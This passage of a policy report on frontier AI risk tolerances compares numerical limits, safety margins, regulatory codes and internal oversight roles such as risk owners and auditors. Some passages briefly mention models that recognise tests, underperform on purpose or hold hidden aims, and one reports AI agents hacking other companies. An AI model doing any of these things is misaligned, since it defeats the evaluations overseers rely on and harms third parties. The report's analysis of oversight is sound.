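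Using only the best guess of 2% would lead the developer to underestimate the risk. Suppose it thinks the true figure has a 25% chance of being 0.2%, a 50% chance of being 2%, and a 25% chance of being 20%. With safeguards that stop 97.5% of attempts, the annual risk averages about 2.9%, nearly three times the 1% tolerance, because the 20% case raises the average much more than the 0.2% case lowers it. The safeguards would have to stop about 99.2% of attempts to bring the average down to the tolerance.

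A safety margin is a simpler way to deal with the problem. The developer could require its estimated risk to be no more than a tenth of its tolerance, or 0.1% a year. At the best guess of 2%, its safeguards would then have to stop 99.75% of attempts, the same share they would have to stop to meet the full 1% tolerance if the true figure were 20%. A tenfold margin therefore protects against a tenfold underestimate, but it makes the safeguards harder to test. A tester would need to see about 1,200 blocked attempts in a row, instead of about 120, to be 95% confident that they met the target.

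A margin can also grow so large that the limit becomes useless. Suppose the developer is equally unsure about the number of attempts, which could be from two to 200 a year. In the best case, with two attempts and a 0.2% chance of success, the annual risk without any safeguards is only 0.4%. In the worst case, the safeguards must stop 99.975% of attempts. Doubling the tolerance to 2% would lower that requirement only to 99.95%. If no available safeguards can meet either requirement, a developer that insists on covering the worst case must halt whether the limit is 1% or 2%.

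The developer could instead choose a smaller margin, provided it did so before seeing the results, but measuring the most uncertain input would often be better. If further tests put the chance of success between 1% and 4%, with 20 attempts a year, the required share would range only from about 95% to 98.7%.

### Misuse and loss of control

This kind of measurement is most practical for misuse. A developer can test whether people with a model complete a step of an attack more often than people without it, and a trial of even one step can replace a guess. Such trials are expensive, and Murray and colleagues point out that nobody could run a realistic one for espionage by a leading state. Trials also can't measure the effect of models that don't exist yet.

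Misuse also has precedents. WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that spread between computers in 2017, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage, according to GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, which estimates that worse versions could plausibly have cost around $100 billion. WannaCry stopped after seven hours only because its code contained an accidental off switch. Two worms are too few to establish how often such attacks happen, but they help analysts judge how much damage one could do. For biological weapons, the absence of recent attacks puts a rough upper limit on how often they occur.

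Loss of control has no comparable history. Three years without a catastrophe would rule out only an annual risk above about 63%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out an annual risk above 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and the calculation assumes that AI stays the same, although it will change over that time.

Tests can't provide a reliable risk estimate if a model can recognise them. Suppose a model behaves well in all 10,000 test runs. If the tests are just like real use, the developer can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than about 1 in 3,300 runs. If the model can tell that it is being tested, the results may reveal nothing about how it acts elsewhere. Misuse estimates also become less accurate if a model underperforms on purpose, but testers can train or prompt it to do better on a hacking task. Bringing out a hidden aim that nobody has described is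 much harder.

Murray and colleagues designed their method to cover both misuse and loss of control. But SaferAI told the commenter that it was pursuing "a very different approach" to loss of control, a more qualitative one. A developer that adopts a numerical tolerance for cyberattacks may therefore have no credible risk estimate to compare with a tolerance for losing control of its models.

### Whether weak estimates should decide

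The argument for estimating AI risks anyway is that every release already implies a tolerance. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, a company that releases a system accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon with its help. Without an estimate, the company can't tell whether the increase it is accepting is 0.01% or 1%.

Numbers make dangers easier to compare. They also help analysts account for dependencies between risks, which qualitative ratings don't do systematically, as Paté-Cornell (2025) argues in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*. And a numerical prediction is much easier to test than a prediction that damage will rise "significantly". If a model predicts that AI will increase the damage from ransomware tenfold and the damage barely changes, analysts know that they have something to correct.

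The opposing argument is that people give numbers more weight than they deserve, especially when they look precise. A release committee that sees an estimate of 0.8% and a limit of 1% may approve the model without asking whether the true figure could be 8%. Koessler and colleagues therefore argue that risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them, and SaferAI's warning about its own figures supports the same approach.

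The two sides agree that developers should produce estimates and that today's figures shouldn't be trusted to settle a close decision. The stronger case for now is for using estimates where the conclusion holds across the whole plausible range, as it does for the safeguards that stop only half of all attempts. When that range includes the limit, a developer needs a reason to go ahead other than a best guess just below the limit.

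Estimates can also help a developer choose better capability thresholds. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* considers attacks that cause $10 billion and $100 billion in damage. It concludes that the larger attack is a poor trigger for costly safeguards specific to the grid, because a model that let less skilled attackers carry it out would probably pose more serious dangers elsewhere. The $10 billion attack looks considerably easier and may be a more useful basis for a threshold.

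## Who should set the tolerance, and at what level

Even a perfect estimate of a model's risk would not determine how much risk is acceptable. ISO 31000 leaves that decision to the organisation, which is reasonable when a company is mainly risking its own money. A frontier AI developer earns the profit from a release, but most of the people a cyberattack or pandemic would hurt are neither its customers nor its shareholders. The developer also can't lose more than it owns. If a company worth $50 billion contributed to a disaster costing $1 trillion, other people would bear at least 95% of the cost.

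For this reason, Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the limit, and better incentives to choose one that suits society. Regulators of other dangerous industries have set such limits for decades.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

US aviation has a single limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The British nuclear industry has two limits for a plant's annual risk of killing a member of the public, which is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

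Between those two figures, the operator must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The rule originated in the UK's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, and the shipping and US aerospace industries now use it.

ALARP can require more safeguards than a single limit does. In the invented example of 20 attempted cyberattacks a year, safeguards that stopped 97.5% of attempts met the 1% tolerance for a $500 million loss, so the limit required nothing more. Stopping 99% would reduce the annual risk to 0.4% and the expected loss from $5 million to $2 million. If the improvement cost $4 million a year, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test because it would save only $3 million. The developer would probably still have to make it under ALARP, because $4 million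 is not grossly more than $3 million, but could refuse an improvement that cost $300 million.

Critics call ALARP vague and say it leads to harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation. For AI, poor estimates would make it even vaguer. If each attempt's chance of success could be anywhere from 0.2% to 20%, the same improvement might save anywhere from $300,000 to $28 million a year, and a developer that didn't want to pay for it could choose the lower figure.

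Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators had apparently copied their risk limits from other industries or countries rather than deriving them from first principles, which may be why so many use 1 in a million a year for the death of an individual. Regulators agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable annual probability ranges from 1 in a million for the transport of dangerous substances in the UK to 1 in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

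### Why the numbers do not carry over

The aviation limit is set per flight hour, and AI has no agreed equivalent. If the hours counted are those in which a model is available, a limit of one in a billion per hour allows one catastrophe in about 114,000 years. If each copy's working hours are counted separately and a million copies run all year, the same limit allows about nine catastrophes a year. Counting conversations would be no better, since a service with a billion conversations a day could have one catastrophe a day.

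The nuclear limits raise a different problem because they cap the risk to each person near a plant, and few people live near any one plant. If 10,000 people each face a 1 in a million annual risk, the expected toll is one death per century. An AI model could affect anyone, and across eight billion people the same individual risk would mean 8,000 expected deaths a year. That average could come from about 8,000 separate deaths every year or from a 1 in a million annual chance of killing everyone at once. Both cases would meet the same limit on individual risk, so a regulator would need a separate limit on disasters that kill many people together.

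Both industries also regulate machines that stay much the same after approval, whereas new tools and prompting methods can make an AI model more dangerous after its release.

A regulator would also have to decide what period, area and kinds of harm the limit covers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period might suit the business cycle, but it could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. US nuclear safety goals cover people within one mile of a plant for individual risk and within 50 miles for societal risk, while a limit for AI might have to cover the whole world. The limit might also count only direct effects, including harm by criminals who use the model but not harm to workers it displaces.

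A risk limit that covers fewer hazards should be stricter. US regulators once limited the risks of explosive debris, toxic release and blast from a rocket launch to 30 in a million each. In 2016 they replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, about the same as the previous total.

Suppose a regulator solved these problems and borrowed a limit for accidents with 1,000 deaths. Under the British limits for transporting dangerous substances, an annual probability above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable. If each successful attack in the invented example killed 1,000 people, the safeguards could let through at most one attempt in 4,000 to meet that limit. A tester would need to see about 12,000 blocked attempts in a row to be 95% confident that they did. To reach the British level for acceptable risk, 1 in a million, the safeguards could let through at most one attempt in 400,000,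 and the test would take about 1.2 million attempts. Some existing limits in other industries are therefore far stricter than anything an AI developer could demonstrate today. To allow the release of such a model, a regulator would have to relax these limits and accept more risk from AI than from transporting dangerous substances.

### Three value choices

Koessler and colleagues identify three trade-offs in choosing a level.

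One question is how to weigh harms against benefits. Greater benefits can justify a looser limit, but somebody has to decide which benefits count and how to measure them. Maritime regulators took aviation's ratio of benefits to deaths, with company revenue as the measure of benefits, and applied it to shipping. If aviation earned $1 billion for every death it caused, for example, the same method would allow an AI company with annual revenue of $50 billion 50 expected deaths a year, or 100 if its revenue doubled. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances. Revenue also doesn't show whether the people who benefit are the ones at risk.

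Koessler and colleagues argue that benefits should always count when a regulator or company sets a risk limit. Guidance in other industries often rules them out as a reason to exceed that limit later. Anthropic's policy has no such limit, so the company weighs benefits against risk only after it has built a model and estimated its risk.

Whoever sets the tolerance must also decide how much the cost of safeguards should matter. A regulator could loosen the limit when safeguards are expensive, but a poorly funded developer might then ask for a laxer limit than a rich one with an equally dangerous model. Alternatively, as in the British nuclear industry, it could set an upper limit that applies whatever the cost, and require developers to reduce risks below that limit to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Cost would then affect only how far below the limit a developer must reduce a risk.

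The remaining choice is how to treat uncertainty, which means deciding which mistakes are worse. Suppose 5 of the next 100 models are dangerous. A strict limit would stop all five but also delay 30 harmless models. A looser one would delay only five harmless models but let two dangerous ones through. Better tests would reduce both kinds of error, but the regulator would still have to decide how many harmless models it is willing to delay to stop a dangerous one.

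Koessler and colleagues favour a larger safety margin where the harm is more serious or harder to reverse. The Dutch nuclear industry applies a similar principle. It accepts an annual probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident with 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths. Each tenfold increase in deaths makes the limit a hundred times stricter, so the permitted expected number of deaths falls as accidents get larger. A developer that capped only its expected loss would not have this extra protection against the largest disasters.

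### Limits that developers set themselves

Campos et al. and Koessler et al. both treat company-set limits as a stopgap until regulators act. Developers can adopt a limit faster than a legislature can, and they know more about their own models.

The stopgap is still largely missing, since none of the twelve companies in the SaferAI study had published a probability. The first company to publish one gives its critics a number to quote and gains no protection from competitors that don't. A self-imposed limit also can't control the total risk from all developers.

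The stopgap risks becoming permanent. Regulators have copied one another's nuclear and transport limits, and they could just as easily copy whatever limits AI companies have already adopted. A lax first limit might then last for years, even though no public body had ever judged it acceptable.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it gives no figure for how much risk may remain. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets out one way to comply. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code is voluntary, and its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed. Companies that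 don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance another way.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the official English text, requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. They may give these estimates in numbers, such as a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, or in words, such as "moderate" or "critical".

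Developers must also describe and justify their criteria for accepting a risk. These criteria are normally risk tiers, which must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities. A developer may include its risk estimates in a tier's definition. At least one tier must be one the model has not reached, and the developer must outline the safeguards it would need at each tier. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lacked such an outline for its Critical level.

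Developers must include a safety margin when they compare a model with their risk criteria. The margin has to allow for later gains in capability, tests that miss some of the model's capabilities, and attackers who get around safeguards. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

The developer may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must take steps such as restricting or withdrawing the model, add safeguards, and reassess the risks. Limits on individual risks alone don't cover the overall risk.

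The Code requires a form of risk tolerance. Each developer must set its own criteria for acceptable risk and may not go ahead when a model fails them, but the criteria need not include a probability. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers must define the acceptable level of risk beforehand, so that they can't adjust it to suit a particular release.

That protection is incomplete, because a developer may update its framework and could loosen a tier before a release. It must record how and why it changed the framework, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the new version within five business days of confirming the update, so the regulator would have the developer's reasons in writing.

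Anthropic has signed the Code, so it has to reconcile this rule with its policy of weighing benefits and competitors. It could try writing both considerations into its criteria for acceptable risk, and the Code's section on those criteria doesn't expressly forbid this. The AI Office would then have to decide whether a risk can be acceptable because other companies are taking it too.

The Office has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, get access to models for testing, require safeguards, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

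Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models that pose systemic risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that it is new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

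*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that by October the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. These steps concern incidents and compliance, and none of the reports describes the Office rejecting a company's limit as too lax. It would have grounds to do so, since the Code requires tiers to be "appropriate" and the developer to justify them, but it would need enough experts to challenge the developer's reasoning. When the Code came out, the experts who led work on its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

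### California's SB 53 and Amodei's proposal

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, and how the developer applies safeguards.

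The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This sets a severity threshold, as the definitions in OpenAI's and xAI's frameworks do, but the only guide to probability is the word "material". A developer doesn't have to state how likely such an incident must be for the developer to stop.

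SB 53 therefore requires a company to describe its own thresholds, but doesn't require the remaining risk to be acceptable. Its main effect is to make the description binding. A company that breaks its published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and one that materially changes the framework must publish its reasons within 30 days. In 2025, xAI and Google both weakened parts of their frameworks without clearly explaining why. But because the law penalizes companies for breaking their commitments without requiring any particular commitment, it gives cautious legal departments a reason to commit to less.

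Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a larger role for the government. Frontier developers would have to carry out risk assessments, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies, and the government could block risky training. Amodei also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

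| Rule | Who chooses the limit | Form of the limit | If a model exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision | Capability tiers, to which the developer may add risk estimates | The developer must not proceed until the risk is acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Capability thresholds that the developer describes | The developer must do what its own framework promises |
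| Amodei's proposal | The government | Capability thresholds in law | The government could block the model |

Of the three, only Amodei's proposal would take the final decision away from the developer. It would bind all developers under the same law, which addresses Anthropic's complaint that a company acting alone falls behind. However, it relies on capability thresholds, so officials would still need to decide how much risk those thresholds should allow. The most knowledgeable companies would probably advise them, and each has an interest in a threshold that its next model can pass.

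No single government represents everyone at risk. A model that California or the EU considers safe enough could still help criminals attack a hospital in Kenya, whose patients had no say in setting the risk tolerance.

### Thresholds from outside the industry

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, offers companies and governments guidance on limits in eight areas. Company frameworks commonly include three of these: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and model autonomy. The other five are persuasion and manipulation, deception, toxicity, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. A company that sets its own thresholds may overlook the last few or choose to leave them out.

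In their article for Tech Policy Press, the Berkeley researchers point out that manufacturers of food and medicines aren't the sole judges of whether their products are safe. They want governments, academics and civil society to help choose thresholds for AI and check whether models have crossed them. They don't regard industry bodies as independent when leading developers provide nearly all their funding. They also want the government institutes that test AI models to help set the thresholds and warn when a model is approaching one.

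One proposed definition of an intolerable-risk threshold is a measurable point at which a specific dangerous scenario becomes possible. This is not strictly a risk tolerance, because a possible scenario can still be very unlikely. Such a threshold could stop a model before anyone knows how likely the harm is, but it wouldn't show whether the thresholds for cyberattacks and discrimination allow similar amounts of risk, or how much risk the public would accept.

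### The 2025 survey

The largest body of evidence on specialists' views is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, OECD.AI and the University of Oxford. Of the 379 experts invited, most of whom belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, 166 took part in September and October 2024. They were asked to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and about 127 answered the questions on who should set thresholds.

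| Who should set thresholds | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts clearly rejected leaving the decision to companies, even temporarily. This counts against the stopgap, though a company that consulted outsiders before choosing its limit would not be deciding alone. The experts also agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44).

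They gave almost equal, lukewarm support to setting the level by expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about inferring it from the risks people accept in activities such as driving (−0.02). They supported the British nuclear pattern of an unacceptable level at the top (1.25), a broadly acceptable one at the bottom (0.91) and something like ALARP in between (0.90). They also wanted separate limits for different types of harm, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22).

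Respondents from companies were less supportive of basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, averaging −0.08 compared with 0.70 for everyone else. Schuett and colleagues warn that respondents were never asked directly whether thresholds are appropriate, so the questions may have led them to assume that they are. The answers also predate the EU Code and the incidents of 2026.

The survey can't show what the public would tolerate. Its experts gave public input the lowest score of any source (0.66), compared with 1.43 for academic and research institutions, though academics were the largest group of respondents. Schuett and colleagues also ran an open consultation, but it drew only 45 people, who had heard about it through the OECD.AI website, email or LinkedIn. By contrast, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission consulted the public when it set its safety goals in the 1980s.

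Some respondents worried that members of the public lack the technical knowledge to contribute. That is a good reason not to ask them which score on a hacking test is dangerous, but a weaker reason to exclude them from deciding how many deaths a year would be too many, or whether cheaper medicines justify a higher risk of a pandemic. A representative panel could answer those questions after hearing from experts, and a regulator could turn the panel's answers into a limit. Developers would then have to show which capabilities and safeguards keep risk within that limit.

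The experts did not settle how binding such a limit should be. They agreed that exceeding a risk threshold should lead a company to examine the model further before releasing it (average score 1.49). Their average score was exactly zero on whether exceeding the threshold should strictly rule out release, mainly because they considered current risk estimates too unreliable.

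## Whether risk owners and independent oversight change decisions

A risk tolerance, whoever sets it, protects people only if those inside the company apply it when they make release decisions. Campos and colleagues therefore propose four roles. The risk owner is a senior manager who decides how to handle a particular risk and answers for the result. The chief risk officer runs the risk management process and challenges the owners' decisions, but owns no risk. The board oversees senior management, usually through an audit or risk committee. Internal auditors check whether the process and the safeguards work, and they report to the board's committee rather than to the managers they examine.

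Campos and colleagues keep these roles apart because managers who decide on a release are often under pressure to meet a deadline or performance target. Staff at each level of management also have an incentive to pass on good news, so leaders may hear only a fraction of what employees know about a risk. If half the bad news gets through each of three levels, only an eighth reaches the top. A risk officer and an auditor who deal directly with the board give it another way to hear bad news.

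### One release decision

Suppose the developer in the invented example has finished its 70-point model. Its safeguards stop 97.5% of the 20 cyberattacks it expects each year, which leaves an annual risk of about 2.5%, above its 1% tolerance. A competitor plans to release a similar model next week.

The head of product owns this risk. She could delay the release or restrict it to vetted customers. Instead, she argues that new identity checks will deter most criminals and reduce attempts from 20 to eight. That lowers the estimate to 1%, just within the limit, and she proposes to release the model on schedule. She may be right about the checks, but her bonus depends on the launch, and she revised the estimate only after the model had failed.

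The chief risk officer asks what evidence supports the estimate of eight attempts. He learns that nobody has tested the identity checks against people using stolen documents, and his own staff still expect 20 attempts. He doesn't block the release, because he would then own the decision and could no longer judge it independently. He puts his objection in writing and sends both estimates to the board's risk committee.

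The directors don't need to understand the safeguards to notice that the estimate fell in the same week it needed to. They overrule the head of product and allow only vetted customers to use the model until somebody has tested the checks.

The internal auditors take no part in the decision. A month later, they test the safeguards and find that the main filter doesn't run on one route into the model, which carries a tenth of the traffic. If a tenth of criminals' attempts also use that route, the safeguards stop only about 88% of attempts, and 20 attempts a year would carry a risk of nearly 12%. The head of product and the risk officer had argued about the number of attempts, but both had accepted the 97.5% figure without checking it. Anthropic had a real failure of this kind, an eleven-month gap in its filters for contractors.

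If the head of product had also been the chief risk officer, probably nobody would have questioned her figure. If the auditors had worked for her, they might have found it harder to report the missing filter. But it makes sense for her to own the risk, because she can postpone the launch or move engineers onto the filter, which a risk officer with no product to run can't do.

### The EU Code and the companies' scores

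The EU Code of Practice adopts almost the same division. A signatory that follows this division is presumed to have met the Code's requirement to allocate responsibility, while one that organises itself differently would have to justify its arrangement. The Code expects risk owners to be executives who run the activities that create the risk, and to delegate narrower responsibilities to the managers of particular products or research areas. The executive who monitors risk management must not run any of those activities. Small and medium-sized companies may use simpler arrangements.

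Stelling and colleagues looked for similar roles in the twelve frameworks they scored in 2025.

| Role | Who should hold it under the EU Code | Highest score in the study | Other scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk owner | Executives such as the head of research or product | Microsoft, 75% | Seven companies at 10% or below |
| Chief risk officer | An executive who does not run research or product development | Anthropic, 75% | Eight companies at 0% |
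| Internal audit | A head of internal audit or similar, with a supporting team | Microsoft, 50% | Seven companies at 0% |
| Board oversight | A board committee or a suitable independent body | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Nine companies at 10% or below |

The median score on the criterion for an executive risk officer was 0%. The median for governance as a whole was 20%, whereas a company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 75%. This gap of 55 percentage points was the widest in the study. Anthropic scored highest with 49%, followed by G42 with 38%. Google DeepMind scored 12%. The previous version of its framework named three councils that oversaw safety decisions, but the 2025 version referred only to an "appropriate governance function".

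Most of the frameworks explain how the company decides whether to go ahead, but few give anyone independent the job of challenging that decision. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining this process, and six scored 75%.

Some of the gaps should be easy to close. Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA all scored 0% on internal audit because their frameworks give internal auditors no role in checking AI risks, but large listed companies normally have such auditors already. All the study's scores cover only what companies publish, so a company could raise its own by adding a paragraph about an oversight committee, even if that committee never blocks a decision.

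### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic earned its 75% for having a Responsible Scaling Officer. Stelling and colleagues could not tell from the 2025 policy whether the officer made decisions or advised the people who did. Under version 3.4 of the policy, the officer oversees its implementation and approves decisions to develop or deploy models. The chief executive and the officer make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. The officer also makes judgement calls about what the policy means, can propose changes to it, and is one of the people who receive reports that staff have broken it.

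Campos and colleagues would separate these jobs. An officer who has approved a release has a reason to defend it afterwards and to interpret the policy so that the approval looks correct. One advantage of combining the jobs is that managers can ignore an adviser more easily than someone whose approval they need. But the policy doesn't specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. It also doesn't stop the officer from running research, which the EU Code forbids for the executive who monitors risk. Anthropic may have dealt with this in the separate documents it uses for legal requirements that go beyond its policy.

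The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust provide part of the missing check. The board, in consultation with the trust, must approve changes to the policy. The trust approves outside reviewers and can demand an outside review of any Risk Report. Employees can report a breach to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and a complaint about the officer must also go to a board member.

Anthropic also promises not to restrict what outside reviewers publish, except to protect confidential information. This is an improvement on 2025, when all twelve companies scored zero on a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

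However, the board and the trust normally see a Risk Report only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so they could publish a serious objection more than a month after the company had acted on the report. Anthropic wants to move towards completing outside reviews before the board and trust consider a report, but it hasn't committed to this.

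The board and the trust have to approve a report only if marginal risk played a "major role" in the decision. Because the officer's duties include interpreting the policy, the officer seems able to decide whether marginal risk played that role, and so whether the board must approve the officer's own decision.

Anthropic's policy provides for regular internal reviews but doesn't establish an independent audit team. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but doesn't assess "substantive outcomes". The firm could therefore confirm that Anthropic published a report on time without checking whether the filters described in it were running.

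### OpenAI's committees and xAI's unnamed owners

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly, since its Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations and the board can reverse the leaders' decisions. But the leaders may decide without the group. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for both the advisory group and the board committee that oversees safety, but zero for both an executive risk officer and internal audit.

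OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on legal compliance, assigns responsibility to companies instead of people. One US company is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the EU Code. The Irish company's board oversees the risks for EU purposes. The Irish company provides OpenAI's models in the EU, so it could presumably keep a model off the European market, but its directors probably could not stop the US company from training one. The section on responsibility does not name an executive as the owner of any particular risk, and it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail.

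xAI uses the term "risk owner" but has not published who the owners are or which risks they own. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), last updated on 30 December, made them responsible for reducing risks, watching for serious incidents and carrying out periodic audits of whether the company was following the framework. The owners would therefore have been auditing their own work.

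The next version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June. It no longer assigns this task to risk owners, nor does it assign it to independent auditors. It mentions risk owners only in its section on incidents. Its governance section is two sentences long and almost identical to a passage in OpenAI's May document. Both promise structures "designed to meet the requirements of applicable laws" but don't describe those structures. xAI may have named risk owners internally, and it has reason to, since the European Commission lists it as a signatory to the Code's safety and security chapter.

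The December version kept xAI's earlier limits of 1 in 2 for dishonesty on MASK and 1 in 20 for answers to restricted questions. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an earlier version, says MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk", so even a much stricter limit on dishonesty might do little to prevent a loss of control. The limit on restricted questions was stricter and more relevant.

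The June version contains neither figure. xAI now promises to go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable with a safety margin, a firmer commitment than it made before. But it doesn't publish the level of risk it would accept or the size of the margin, so outsiders can't use test results to show that it has broken this promise, as they could have with its old limits.

### Evidence from banks

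Banks have had chief risk officers long enough for researchers to compare those with strong and weak ones. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they combined six measures into an index of how strong and independent a bank's risk management was:

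- whether it had a chief risk officer;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives;
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance;
- whether the committee met more often than average.

The study focused mainly on tail risk, the danger of very large losses, which it measured by the average return on a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days each year.

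Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the 2007–2008 financial crisis. They also earned higher profits relative to their assets, and their shares performed better. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next, even when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time. But without any adjustments, the correlation between the previous year's score and tail risk was not statistically significant.

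Having a chief risk officer was not enough to protect a bank in the crisis. All the banks had one by 2008, up from 40% in 1994, but some still fared much worse than others. The officers differed greatly in seniority. Across the whole period, banks had a risk officer about 81% of the time, but the officer was among the five highest-paid executives only about 21% of the time. Ellul and Yerramilli also cite a study of mortgage lenders by Keys and co-authors, which found lower default rates where risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay. An AI company that appoints a junior risk officer may therefore gain little.

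The study can't establish that strong risk managers made banks safer, because cautious banks may both take fewer risks and hire powerful risk officers. Evidence from the 1998 Russian financial crisis supports this explanation. Banks with high tail risk that year had weaker risk management over the following decade, and they didn't strengthen it more than other banks did. Further statistical tests by Ellul and Yerramilli suggested that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not account for the whole relationship, but they admit that the two explanations are very hard to separate. In a later review, *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance*, Ellul (2015) concludes that a strong risk function can restrain tail risk when it is compatible with an appropriate business model and culture.

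The comparison with AI companies is weaker still because the study measured losses to a bank's own shareholders. A bank's risk officer can argue that a risky trade might ruin the bank, but a risk officer at an AI company may have to argue against a release that would make the company money and endanger other people, which is a harder argument to win. The banking results are therefore better evidence that a risk officer could protect an AI company from its own mistakes than that one could protect the public.

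Bank risk officers also work with records of defaults and market losses, and researchers can check their performance against daily share prices. The most serious AI risks have no such record, so if an AI company avoids a catastrophe for ten years, nobody will be able to tell whether its risk officer helped prevent one.

### Paperwork or accountability

Critics can argue that without a binding tolerance, these roles produce only paperwork. In the release example, the chief risk officer could object because the 2.5% estimate exceeded the 1% limit. Without that limit, the head of product could have recorded the 2.5% risk, signed the entry and released the model. If the risk officer had called the figure high, the head of product could have replied that it was acceptable, and the auditors could have confirmed only that she had filled in the register correctly. Ellul and Yerramilli took seriously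 a similar possibility at banks, which might appoint risk managers to satisfy regulators while traders and executives kept the real power.

Supporters can reply that naming an owner makes it clear who is responsible for a breach. If a filter fails for eleven months while a whole department is responsible for it, each person can assume that somebody else is checking. A named owner knows the board will ask why nobody noticed, and so has a reason to check.

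This reply is strongest for specific safeguards. If a company promises that a filter runs on all traffic, an auditor can test whether the filter's owner has kept that promise, even if the company has never decided how much risk it will accept. A company could therefore benefit from naming owners and auditing its safeguards before it agrees on a tolerance. The reply is much weaker for the overall level of risk. Without a tolerance, the risk owner has no limit to breach, so if the company's annual risk rises from 1% to 5%, there may be nobody to hold responsible for the increase, even with a named person in charge.

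A risk owner also needs the authority to act. A manager who can't postpone a launch or get engineers to repair a filter can only take the blame when something goes wrong. The EU Code partly guards against this by requiring companies to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. It also places ownership with senior executives, who can usually delay a product, though they may pass part of the responsibility to managers below them who often can't.
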